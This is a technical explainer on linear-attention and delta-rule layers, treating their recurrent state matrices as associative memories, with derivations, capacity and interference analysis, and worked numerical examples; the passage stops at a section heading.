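# Recurrent states as associative memories in linear-attention and delta-rule models

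## What does it mean to call a recurrent state a memory of keys and values?

Linear attention is a family of neural-network layers for processing sequences, chiefly text. Each layer stores information from earlier text in a matrix of fixed size, whereas the softmax attention of the standard transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token and so needs more memory as the text grows. Close relatives are RWKV, a line of recurrent language models; gated linear attention, in which old content fades; and DeltaNet, which corrects old content as well as adding new. Researchers commonly describe the matrix as an associative memory, a store that returns the content filed under a given address. In this description, the layer stores one item for each token and looks items up when it processes later tokens.

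A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between tokens, using several heads that run in parallel, each with its own trained weights, and then processes each token separately. The layer adds its result to each token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

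### From a growing cache to a fixed matrix

For token number $t$, a head multiplies the incoming vector $x_t$ by three trained matrices and obtains a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The key is the address, the value is the content, and the query is the address to look up. Keys and queries have $d_k$ entries and values have $d_v$. Softmax attention then produces the output

$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} a_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}.$$

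Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe how the head compares the query with every key so far, sharpens the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. (Working models also divide the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$, a constant that makes no difference here.) The head needs all the earlier keys and values to do this, so it stores them in a cache that grows by one key and one value per token. Token $n$ requires $n$ comparisons, so the total work grows with the square of the sequence length.

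Now remove the softmax and use the raw dot products as weights. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, give the derivation in one line:

$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} v_j\,(k_j^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{t} v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q_t = S_t\, q_t.$$

The middle step only moves the brackets. The product $k_j^\top q_t$ is a number, but $v_j k_j^\top$ is a matrix, the outer product of the two vectors, whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th entry of the value times the $b$-th entry of the key. Once the brackets sit around the keys and values, the query is a common factor and the head no longer needs the individual pairs. It needs only their sum, the state matrix $S_t$, with $d_v$ rows and $d_k$ columns. Each new token changes that sum by one term:

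$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

This is the additive rule. The change a token makes to the state is its write, and the product $S_t q_t$ is the read. The exponential in softmax attention prevents the same regrouping because it combines each query with each key inside a nonlinear function.

With $d_k = d_v = 128$, a common size, the matrix has 16,384 entries. A softmax cache of that size gains 256 numbers per token, so it becomes larger than the matrix after 64 tokens. The matrix then saves memory, but Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) state in their survey, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, that a query cannot pick out a single past token from the matrix as it can from the cache, which is a list.

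The recurrence also has a parallel form. Put the queries, keys and values of a whole text of $N$ tokens side by side as the columns of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. Then all the outputs together are

$$O = V\,\big(M \odot K^\top Q\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the mask $M$ has a one in row $j$, column $t$ when $j \le t$ and a zero elsewhere, so that no token reads from its own future. This version never forms a state matrix, yet it yields exactly the same outputs. It costs more arithmetic on long texts, but it consists of large matrix products that a graphics processor does quickly, whereas the recurrence has to go token by token. Most training code now splits a text into chunks, uses the parallel form within each chunk and hands a state matrix from one chunk to the next. In generation, where each token depends on the one before, the recurrence is the natural choice and every token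 costs the same.

### Feature maps and the denominator

The first linear-attention models replaced the exponential in the softmax rather than simply deleting the softmax. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) replaced $\exp(q \cdot k)$ with $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, where the feature map $\phi$ transforms each vector separately, so the multiplications can be regrouped as before. A feature map that reproduces the exponential exactly exists, but its output has infinitely many dimensions. Katharopoulos and colleagues instead used $\phi(x) = \mathrm{elu}(x) + 1$, applied to each entry, which equals $x + 1$ for positive $x$ and $e^x$ otherwise. This makes every entry positive, and therefore every attention weight. They preferred it to the simpler function that sets negative entries to zero because that function has zero gradient for negative inputs, so training cannot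 adjust them.

They also kept the softmax's denominator. Besides the matrix, the head carried a vector $z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)$ and divided each read by a single number:

$$o_t = \frac{S_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t \cdot \phi(q_t)}.$$

The division makes the read a weighted average of the stored values again. If a text contains only one key-value pair, repeated twice, the read returns the value itself, whereas without the denominator it would return twice the value. Outputs stay in the range of the stored values however long the text is.

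Schlag and colleagues found two problems with this normalisation. The vector $z_t$ sums positive numbers, so it keeps growing, which can make the computation unstable. The denominator also stops balancing additions and removals once a layer does both, as theirs did with the delta rule. They instead divided each mapped key and query by the sum of its own entries, which made the old denominator unnecessary in their language-modelling experiments. According to Tan and colleagues, later models may leave the read unnormalised, normalise the head's output or apply learned gates. Under the additive rule, normalising the output makes the denominator almost redundant, because dividing by a positive number changes only the length of a read, which the normalisation then resets. Without a denominator, features need not be positive, so keys and queries can point in any direction, including opposite ones.

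From here on, $k$ and $q$ stand for the vectors after any feature map. Papers lay out the matrix differently. Katharopoulos and colleagues put keys along the rows, which gives the transpose of $S$ here, and multiply by the query from the left. The output has the same entries either way.

### A memory with two entries

Take keys and values with two entries each. The first token has key $(1,0)$ and value $(2,1)$, and the second has key $(0,1)$ and value $(-1,3)$. The two writes add up to

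$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Reading with the query $(1,0)$ gives the first value, $(2,1)$, and reading with $(0,1)$ gives the second, $(-1,3)$. Both reads are exact because the keys are at right angles. The query's dot product with the other key is zero, so the other value contributes nothing. A query halfway between the keys, $(1,1)$, returns the sum of the two values, $(1,4)$. In two dimensions, at most two keys can be at right angles to each other, so a third key would have a nonzero dot product with at least one of them, and reading with that key would add a multiple of the third value to the result.

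For the same two pairs and the query $(1,0)$, softmax attention gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and outputs about $(1.19, 1.54)$, a blend that resembles neither value. If the query is ten times longer, the first weight rises above 0.9999 and the output is $(2,1)$ to three decimal places. The linear read with the longer query is $(20,10)$. A longer query makes softmax attention more selective but only scales a linear read. In a linear read, the mixture of stored values depends on the angles between the query and the keys and on the lengths of the keys. To pick out one item, a linear-attention head must therefore rely on how its keys are arranged.

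The example also shows what the sum discards. Reading $S$ with $(1,1)$ gives $(1,4)$ and reading it with $(1,-1)$ gives $(3,-2)$. These two keys are at right angles as well, and

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A text that produced those two pairs, with the halves absorbed into the values, would give the same matrix $S$, so $S$ does not determine which pairs were written.

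### From correlation matrices to fast weights

Storing pairs as a sum of outer products is much older than the transformer, with Teuvo Kohonen's correlation matrix memory of 1972 an early example. Schlag and colleagues place it in a line of work that runs from Donald Hebb's informal learning rule of 1949 through Karl Steinbuch's work of the early 1960s to Günther Palm's in 1980 and the Hopfield networks of 1982. They also cite Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations of 1990, which use outer products to bind "roles" to "fillers", the equivalents of keys and values. In all of these, the designer fixed the rule and supplied the patterns, and so knew what the matrix held.

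A second line of work concerned weights that change at two speeds. In an ordinary neural network, training sets the weights, and afterward only the activations vary with the input. In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that the effective strength of a connection is a slow weight multiplied by a fast one that depends on context. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut studied a network in which the strength of each connection was the sum of two weights with different learning rates.

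Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the two lines together in 1991 and 1992. In his system one network computes two vectors from each input, and their outer product becomes a change to the weights of a second network:

$$W_t = \sigma\big(W_{t-1} + a_t b_t^\top\big), \qquad y_t = W_t x_t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the value and $b_t$ is the key. Unlike the additive rule, this one applies a function $\sigma$ to the matrix and uses the input itself as the query. Schlag and colleagues claim that the new step was using gradient descent to train the first network to produce useful changes, whereas earlier systems relied on a fixed recipe and given patterns. Schmidhuber is one of the paper's three authors, so it is an interested source on priority, though readers can compare the equations themselves.

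In a linear-attention head, the slow weights are the matrices that turn $x_t$ into a query, a key and a value. Training sets them once, over many texts. The fast weights are the entries of $S_t$, which start at zero for each new text and change with every token. One can regard $S_t$ as stored data, or equally as the weights of a very small network that maps a query to a value. The slow weights "program" this network in the sense that the keys and values they produce determine the changes to its weights. Because sums and outer products are differentiable, the gradient of a training error at the end of a text can pass back through every write to adjust the slow weights. Irie and Gershman contrast this with the conventional recurrent network, whose state is a vector and whose weights are all frozen after training.

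Katharopoulos and colleagues arrived at the same equations while trying to make transformers more efficient. They reported generation up to 4,000 times faster than an ordinary transformer on very long sequences, with similar quality in image generation and speech recognition. They called $S$ the "attention memory", but they argued for the model on the basis of its computational complexity and speed. A year later Schlag and colleagues pointed out that, apart from the normalisation, the linear transformer was the fast-weight system of the early 1990s. Known facts about associative memories therefore applied to it. Such a memory has limited capacity, and adding associations without ever removing any works poorly once it is full.

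### Large models that use such layers

Some of the largest openly released models of 2026 are hybrids that combine layers of this type with softmax attention. Qwen, Alibaba's model group, lists 60 layers for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, in fifteen groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with a forget gate, a factor that shrinks the old state before each write. The model card lists 64 value heads of dimension 128, so if each has its own matrix, the state holds about a million numbers per layer, regardless of text length. Qwen's August 2026 card for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 shows the same three-to-one pattern over 92 layers. Kimi (2026) describes Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as built on Kimi Delta Attention, and Kimi's model card lists 69 such layers and 24 attention layers.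 According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), Kimi's layer has a separate forgetting factor for each key channel, while Gated DeltaNet has one for the whole matrix. Tan and colleagues compared eleven leading open-weight models in September 2026 and found that all of them kept some layers that can retrieve individual tokens. When such a model recalls a detail from far back in a text, the recurrent layers may or may not be responsible.

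### The form of a memory and the use of one

Calling the state matrix an associative memory can mean two different things. The first is a claim about form. The output of the head equals a sum of stored values, each weighted by the match between its key and the query. This is an identity that holds for any vectors, including those of an untrained network with random weights reading random text, so no experiment could refute it and it provides no evidence about what a trained language model does.

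The other claim is that trained models use the matrix as a table of facts: that they file "the key is under the mat" in such a way that a later mention of the key brings back the mat. This could be false while every equation above stays true. Suppose that training led a head to give every token the same unit-length key $k$. The state would then be

$$S_t = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{t} v_j\Big)\, k^\top,$$

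and every read would return the same running total of values, multiplied by a number. Such a head might be quite useful, say as a record of the topic or the language of a text, but it could not look anything up. Real heads could fall anywhere between this case and the clean two-entry table. For the table reading to hold, different items must have keys in well-separated directions, and a later query must line up with the right one. The layers above must also respond to what the read returns, since otherwise the logits would be the same with or without it.

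Even if a head works as a table, a person may not recognise its entries. The key and value both come from the same vector $x_t$, so a head can store "mat" under a key only if the information for both is already at one position, typically brought there by an earlier layer or by a short convolution that blends neighbouring tokens. Above the first layer, as Schlag and colleagues note, $x_t$ can carry information from the whole preceding context. The key may then represent something like "object whose location the text has just given", which doesn't correspond to any single word.

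Kohonen chose the patterns his memory stored, whereas in a modern trained model gradient descent shapes them, with next-token prediction as its only objective. The early papers do not establish how the trained model uses its state matrix. Katharopoulos and colleagues measured image quality, speech recognition accuracy and generation speed, which are compatible with almost any use of the matrix. Schlag and colleagues added synthetic retrieval problems that require the model to return the value for a given key, but training a network only on recall strongly favors learning a lookup table. A language model trains on ordinary text, where looking up an earlier pair helps predict some tokens but is irrelevant to many others.

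## How many associations fit before they interfere?

Suppose a head under the additive rule has written $n$ key-value pairs, and a later token reads the state with one of the stored keys, $k_j$. The read, a sum of values weighted by dot products, then splits into two parts:

$$S k_j = (k_j \cdot k_j)\, v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i .$$

If the keys have length one, the first term is exactly the value being retrieved, and the remaining sum is the interference. The dot product of two such keys measures their overlap, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

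Take the earlier memory with two entries, whose keys were $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and add a third pair, with key $(0.6, 0.8)$, also of length one, and value $(1,1)$:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.6 & -0.2 \\ 1.6 & 3.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Reading with $(1,0)$ now gives $(2.6, 1.6)$ instead of $(2,1)$, because the result also includes 0.6 times the new value. Reading with the new key gives $(1.4, 4.0)$ instead of $(1,1)$, because the new key overlaps with both old keys, which adds 0.6 times the first value and 0.8 times the second to the new value.

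### Exact recall stops at $d_k$ pairs

Interference vanishes for all possible values only if every pair of keys is orthogonal, and a space of $d_k$ dimensions has at most $d_k$ mutually orthogonal directions. Schlag and colleagues concluded that a linear-attention head may be over capacity once a text has more tokens than the keys have dimensions.

This limit holds for any choice of matrix. The third key above equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Reading is linear, so any matrix that returns the first two values exactly must return $0.6\,(2,1) + 0.8\,(-1,3) = (0.4, 3.0)$ for the third key, whatever value it was paired with. Any set of more than $d_k$ keys includes at least one that is a linear combination of the others.

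Below the limit, a model can sometimes read a value without interference even when the keys are not at right angles to each other, because the query need not equal the key. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) state in *Triadic Linear Attention* that a lossless read requires a query at right angles to the keys of all the other pairs. If a memory holds only the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, the query $(1,-0.75)$ has dot product 1 with the first and 0 with the second, so it retrieves only the first value. A model could learn such queries only if it could anticipate which other keys the text would produce.

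Interference between keys that are not at right angles is usually estimated by treating keys and values as random vectors of length one. The dot product of two random keys with 128 entries is typically about $\pm 1/\sqrt{128} \approx \pm 0.09$. For $n$ stored pairs and keys with $d_k$ entries, Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, proves that the expected squared length of the interference is exactly $(n-1)/d_k$ under this model, and *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) arrives at nearly the same ratio of noise to signal, $n/d_k$. With 128 pairs and $d_k = 128$, the interference is about as long as the value being retrieved.

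Trained keys need not be random, and arranging them well reduces interference greatly up to $d_k$ pairs but very little beyond that. Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, use a bound that Lloyd Welch published in 1974. It implies that the squared overlap between two different keys, averaged over all such pairs among $n > d_k$ unit keys, is at least $(n-d_k)/(d_k(n-1))$. If the values are random, summing over the other $n-1$ stored pairs gives an average squared interference of at least $(n-d_k)/d_k$. With $d_k = 128$ and 128 stored pairs, the best arrangement has no interference, while random keys have a squared interference of about 1. With 1,280 pairs, the best arrangement has a squared interference of 9, and random keys have about 10.

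### An early test, and larger feature maps

Schlag and colleagues tested this limit in 2021. Their model processed a list of $n$ key-value pairs, in which every key and every value occurred once, and then received a query for one of the keys. They fixed $d_k$ at 64 and gave each value its own one-hot vector, with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. Training adjusted the key and query vectors to minimise the squared distance between the retrieved value and the correct one. It ended when this loss fell below 0.001 or stopped improving for 1,000 steps. They did this for $n$ from 20 to 600 in steps of 20.

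Plain linear attention, with the feature map $\mathrm{elu}(x)+1$, began to make errors at about 60 pairs. This is close to the geometric limit of 64, so training must have produced nearly orthogonal keys. Qiao's simulations with random keys needed $d_k = 256$ to hold about 63 pairs, even under a looser standard of accuracy.

The other models in the experiment had feature maps that lengthen the key. If $\phi$ turns a key of 64 entries into one of 128, the state has 128 columns and there is room for 128 orthogonal keys, with no additional trained weights. Schlag and colleagues proposed one such map, which they called deterministic parameter-free projection (DPFP). In its simplest form it takes a key $(a,b)$ to four numbers,

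$$\phi(a,b) = \big(r(a)r(b),\; r(-a)r(b),\; r(a)r(-b),\; r(-a)r(-b)\big), \qquad r(x) = \max(0,x),$$

of which at most one is nonzero. Keys from different quadrants of the plane therefore end up at right angles, so that four keys fit where two did before. The price in this small case is that keys from the same quadrant become parallel, and the memory can no longer tell them apart. For 64 entries the general version gives 128, 256 or 384 features depending on a setting, and errors began as the number of pairs approached each of these.

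FAVOR+, a map that approximates the softmax's exponential with random features, did worse, never reaching zero loss even with 512 features. Softmax attention performed best, although it too had trouble converging fully above 500 pairs.

This experiment measured exact recall, since the loss was a squared distance, but success at exact recall did not predict success at translation. When Schlag and colleagues used the same maps to translate between English and German, FAVOR+ with 512 dimensions scored 27.7 BLEU (a measure of agreement with human translations), matching the standard transformer, while DPFP, also with 512 dimensions, scored 27.1.

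### Choosing the best candidate

A language model seldom needs to recover a stored value exactly, because it can choose the right next token as long as the read points more towards that candidate than towards any other. The simplest way to model this is to take the dot product of the read with every stored value and pick the value with the highest score.

With 128 random pairs again stored in a state with $d_k = d_v = 128$, the interference is as long as the correct value, but it is spread over 128 dimensions. Its size along any one fixed direction is only about $\sqrt{127}/128 \approx 0.09$, so the correct value scores $1 \pm 0.09$. A wrong candidate scores about $0 \pm 0.15$, with a wider spread because its own key and value also overlap slightly with the correct ones. The highest of the 127 wrong scores is typically about 0.4. The read is therefore too noisy to use as a copy of the value,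 but the highest score almost always identifies the correct value.

As $n$ grows, the spread of the scores approaches $\sqrt{n}/d$, with $d_k = d_v = d$. The highest of $n$ random scores is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ times the spread (logarithms here and below are natural). It reaches 1, the correct score, when $2 n \log n = d^2$. Capacity for choosing the best candidate therefore grows with the number of matrix entries divided by a logarithm, while capacity for exact recall grows only with $d_k$.

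Two papers of 2026 make this precise. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, define the load of a memory as

$$\lambda = \frac{n \log n}{d^2}$$

The threshold is a load of 1/2 for the best possible square matrix and 1/8 for the additive matrix, which this literature calls Hebbian. These results assume independent Gaussian keys and values, with a different value for each of the $n$ keys (the paper writes $p$ for the number of pairs). For every key, its own value must rank first among the $n$ stored values. Both thresholds hold in the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow without bound while the load stays fixed.

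The 1/2 result is better established than the 1/8 result. Giorlandino and colleagues derived 1/2 with methods from statistical physics, for a simplified problem in which each key has its own fresh set of candidates. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved it for the real problem in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. They also proved that the additive matrix recalls every pair at loads below 1/8, and they state, without printing the argument, that this constant cannot be improved. Giorlandino and colleagues find that recall succeeds below 1/8 and fails above it, but only by treating the scores as independent, which they are not.

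Both numbers follow from a short calculation. At load $\lambda$, the highest incorrect score for a typical query is $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. A typical correct score is 1, so a typical query succeeds up to $\lambda = 1/2$. But each of the $n$ correct scores has its own noise, and the lowest of them falls to about $1 - \sqrt{2\lambda}$. This equals the typical highest incorrect score at $\lambda = 1/8$, where both are one half. Between the two thresholds, the additive matrix answers most queries correctly, as Barnfield and colleagues point out, and fails on a small fraction of exceptional ones.

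The best matrix also retrieves those exceptions correctly. Barnfield and colleagues construct one by reserving a small block of coordinates and storing all the pairs additively in the rest. They then find the pairs whose correct value scores below its strongest rival or only slightly above it, and write these again in the reserved block, giving each the extra strength it lacks. Giorlandino and colleagues instead trained matrices by gradient descent. The correct scores in these matrices clustered just above those of the strongest rivals, whereas in the additive matrix they vary widely. Both methods need all the pairs before the matrix is finished. A linear-attention head writes each pair when it arrives, before later keys are available, so 1/2 is an upper bound for it and 1/8 is the more relevant figure.

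For $d = 128$, the formulas give thresholds of about 350 and 1,160 pairs. These figures are rough because the theory describes very large matrices. Giorlandino and colleagues found that trained matrices with $d$ up to 500 store more pairs than the theory predicts, and that the excess shrinks slowly, in proportion to $1/\log n$. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction, $d^2 \approx n(2\log n - 3\log\log n)$, which matches their simulations well and would raise the second threshold to about 1,800.

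The assumption of independent random vectors matters more for language models. If all keys share a common component, every read includes part of every stored value. If the values also share a common component, these parts add up in one direction, and their sum grows in proportion to $n$ rather than $\sqrt{n}$. Text could easily produce such vectors, though training can also reduce the common components.

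### Accuracy should fall gradually

Interference grows gradually, with no sudden failure at the thresholds. The table gives the random-key model's predictions for a head with $d_k = d_v = 128$ under the additive rule. The last column is approximate because it assumes the scores are independent Gaussians.

| Pairs stored | Load | Interference, relative to the value | Share of pairs identified |
|---|---|---|---|
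| 128 | 0.04 | 1.0 | nearly 100% |
| 350 | 0.13 | 1.7 | over 99% |
| 700 | 0.28 | 2.3 | 86% |
| 1,160 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 55% |
| 2,000 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 23% |

Even at 2,000 pairs, the memory returns the correct value hundreds of times more often than random guessing would. With more pairs, the correct value still tends to rank high. Calculations by Barnfield and colleagues imply that with 16,384 pairs, one for each entry of the matrix, the median correct value ranks above about 84% of the other values. A later layer could combine this weak signal with other evidence.

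Sieberling and colleagues contrast this with sliding-window attention, which keeps the most recent pairs exactly and drops older ones. The additive rule drops no pairs. Because the state is a sum, the order of its terms makes no difference, so overload should impair recall of the first pair in a text as much as recall of the last. If a model recalls recent pairs better than old ones, something else must be the cause, such as a forget gate.

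### Similar keys should suffer most

A stored key interferes in proportion to its overlap with the query key, so one similar key can interfere more than many random ones. In 128 dimensions, a stored key with an overlap of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the squared interference, as much as about 100 random keys. Its value also scores near 0.9, only 0.1 below the correct value. With 128 pairs in the state, noise from the other pairs makes the wrong value score higher about one time in five, whereas errors almost never occur at the same load if all the keys are random. If the same key occurs twice with different values, the overlap is 1 and the read returns the sum of both values. The additive rule cannot resolve this case, which motivates the delta rule.

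Softmax attention handles similar keys better because the exponential magnifies small differences between scores. Qiao measured how strongly a memory responds to a query as the query moves away from the stored key. Linear attention's response fell in a straight line, as the formula requires. Softmax attention's response stayed nearly level while the stored item dominated the read, then fell exponentially.

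Enlarging the memory does not by itself eliminate interference. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) analyses an additive memory whose keys pass through a random feature map, and splits its retrieval error into two terms. Adding features reduces the first term, but the second comes from similarity between the keys and remains however many features the memory has.

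Spreading the keys out can reduce interference, within limits. The Welch bound sets a minimum for the average overlap, but the largest overlaps can be reduced. Ghriss and Chakraborty estimate that 100,000 random keys need about 18,400 dimensions if no two may overlap by more than 0.05. An explicit construction needs 802, and the Welch bound rules out anything below 399. Whether training finds such arrangements has to be tested, and the keys must also reflect the content of the text, which may well contain similar items.

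### Capacity should follow state size

If a head only has to identify values, the number of pairs it can hold should grow with $d_k d_v$, the size of its state. Qiao tested this in simulations with random keys and $d_k = d_v$ from 16 to 256, measuring the largest number of pairs at which the memory still retrieved 95% of them. Capacity grew as $d_k^{1.22}$ when retrieval meant reproducing the value to within a squared relative error of 0.25, and as $d_k^{1.89}$ when it meant picking the right value. The theory predicts exponents of 1 and a little under 2, respectively. The first measured exponent is too high because small memories fall well short of the asymptotic formula, while larger ones come closer to it.

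Qiao also trained small models with 1 to 8 heads of 8 to 64 dimensions each. Total state size accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the retrieval error. Part of that fit is expected because state size is computed from the number and width of the heads, but among models with equal state sizes, neither many small heads nor a few large ones did consistently better.

Sieberling and colleagues enlarged the state while adding very few trained weights. Their layer gives each token a second, short key and writes the outer product of the two keys and the value. This is equivalent to using one long key with $d_k E$ entries, where $E$ is the length of the second key. They tested the layer on multi-query associative recall (MQAR), the standard synthetic test, in which the model reads a list of key-value pairs, then all the keys in random order, and must supply the value for each. With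 keys of 16 entries, and neither forgetting nor the delta rule, each doubling of $E$ roughly doubled the number of pairs the model could hold. At $E = 16$ it held about sixteen times as many as plain linear attention, with 8% more parameters outside the embeddings.

Ghriss and Chakraborty get a similar effect from a feature map that multiplies the key by itself. The features of a unit key $u$ are the entries of the matrix $uu^\top$. This squares the overlap between two keys, so a typical overlap of 0.09 shrinks to 0.008. For 128 random pairs with keys of 128 entries, the interference falls from the full length of the value to about 15% of it. Like the others, this map gains capacity by using more memory. The matrix $uu^\top$ has 8,256 distinct entries, so the state becomes about 65 times larger.

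*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) finds that recall declines smoothly as more key-value pairs are added in models trained on multi-query associative recall (MQAR). It also finds that capacity is roughly proportional to state size. The models can store one pair for every 32 state entries with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and one for every 36 with a vocabulary of 32,768.

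## What does the delta rule overwrite, and what does it disturb?

Consider a head that writes to the key $(1,0)$ twice, first with the value $(2,1)$ and later with $(0,4)$. Text can easily cause this, for instance by giving an object's location and then reporting that someone has moved it. Under the additive rule, a read with $(1,0)$ now returns the sum, $(2,5)$, which matches neither value. Schlag and colleagues replaced the additive rule with the delta rule, an error-correcting update that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. The head first reads the value now stored at the key and then writes only the difference between the new value and the stored one:

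$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

The number $\beta_t$ is the write strength. Schlag and colleagues' layer computes it by applying trained weights to the token's vector $x_t$, then a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1.

In the example, the head reads $(2,1)$ before the second write, so the difference is $(-2,3)$. With $\beta = 1$ the head adds all of it, and a later read returns $(0,4)$. With $\beta = 0.5$ it adds half, and the read returns $(1,2.5)$, midway between the old value and the new one.

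### One gradient step per token

The same update follows from treating the state as a small linear model that predicts values from keys. Its squared error on the current pair, and the gradient of that error, are

$$L(S) = \tfrac12\,\lVert v_t - S k_t\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla L(S) = -(v_t - S k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

The delta rule is one step of gradient descent from $S_{t-1}$ on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\|S k_t - v_t\|^2$, with step size $\beta_t$. As von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues point out in *MesaNet* (2025), the additive rule is also a gradient step, but on the loss $-v_t^\top S k_t$, which has no minimum. Writing the same pair again lowers this loss further, so the additive rule stores the value twice. The squared error reaches zero once the read equals the value, and the delta rule then writes nothing.

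Multiplying out the delta rule separates what it erases from what it adds:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} E_t + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad E_t = I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top .$$

When $k_t$ has length one, $E_t$ multiplies any vector along $k_t$ by $1-\beta_t$ and leaves vectors at right angles to $k_t$ unchanged. With $\beta = 1$ and the key $(1,0)$, it sets the first column of the state to zero and keeps the second. The last term then writes the new value into the first column. If the state also held $(-1,3)$ at the key $(0,1)$, a read with that key still returns $(-1,3)$. Schlag and colleagues regard this as the rule's main advantage over updates that shrink the whole state before each write.

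To see what the key itself returns after the write, multiply both sides by $k_t$:

$$S_t k_t = (1 - \beta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2)\,S_{t-1}k_t + \beta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2\, v_t .$$

If the key has length one and $\beta = 1$, the write erases the old value, and reading with that key returns the new value exactly. If the key has length 2 and $\beta = 1$, the coefficients on the old and new values are $-3$ and $4$, and repeated writes to that key would make the state grow without limit. Schlag and colleagues prevent this by normalising their mapped keys, which keeps each key's length at or below one. Later DeltaNet layers scale keys to length one directly.

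Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, show that a write strength of $1/\lVert k_t\rVert^2$ makes the state return exactly $v_t$ for $k_t$, whatever the key's length. Of all the matrices that do this, the new state is the closest to the old one, measured by the sum of squared changes to the entries. The recurrent layer Longhorn instead uses $\delta_t/(1+\delta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2)$, where $\delta_t$ is the importance given to the newest pair. This strength is always below $1/\lVert k_t\rVert^2$, so each write moves the value returned for $k_t$ toward $v_t$ without overshooting.

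### What the correction does to other keys

The smallest possible change can still damage other associations. After the write, a query $q$ returns

$$S_t\, q = S_{t-1}\, q + \beta_t\,(k_t\cdot q)\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t).$$

The result at $q$ therefore shifts by the correction times the write strength times the overlap between $q$ and the new key. Under the additive rule, it shifts by the new value times the same overlap. So at full strength, the delta rule disturbs the results at other keys more than the additive rule does whenever the correction is longer than the value.

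This happens in the small memory of the earlier sections,

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

when the head writes the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ with the value $(1,1)$. The state already returns $(0.4, 3.0)$ for that key, so the correction is $(0.6,-2.0)$, which is longer than $(1,1)$. The full-strength write gives

$$S' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ -2.0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.36 & -0.52 \\ -0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

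The new key now returns exactly $(1,1)$, but $(1,0)$ returns $(2.36,-0.2)$ instead of $(2,1)$. This error has length 1.25, compared with 0.85 under the additive rule.

| Update for the third pair | Read with (1, 0) | Read with (0, 1) | Read with (0.6, 0.8) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | (2, 1) | (−1, 3) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Additive | (2.6, 1.6) | (−0.2, 3.8) | (1.4, 4.0) | 11.16 |
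| Delta, β = 1 | (2.36, −0.2) | (−0.52, 1.4) | (1, 1) | 4.36 |
| Delta, β = 0.5 | (2.18, 0.4) | (−0.76, 2.2) | (0.7, 2.0) | 2.18 |

With three keys in two dimensions, some error is unavoidable. The additive rule makes its largest error on the new pair. The delta rule at full strength makes errors only on the two old pairs, and its total error is smaller than the additive rule's.

When the state already returns something close to the new value, the correction is small, so the delta rule changes the values returned for other keys less than the additive rule does. Suppose the memory stores only the value $(2,1)$ under the key $(1,0)$. For the key $(0.6,0.8)$ it returns $(1.2,0.6)$, which is close to the new value $(1,1)$. After a full-strength delta write of $(1,1)$ at that second key, the first key returns $(1.88,1.24)$. After an additive write, it would return $(2.6,1.6)$.

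### The result depends on order

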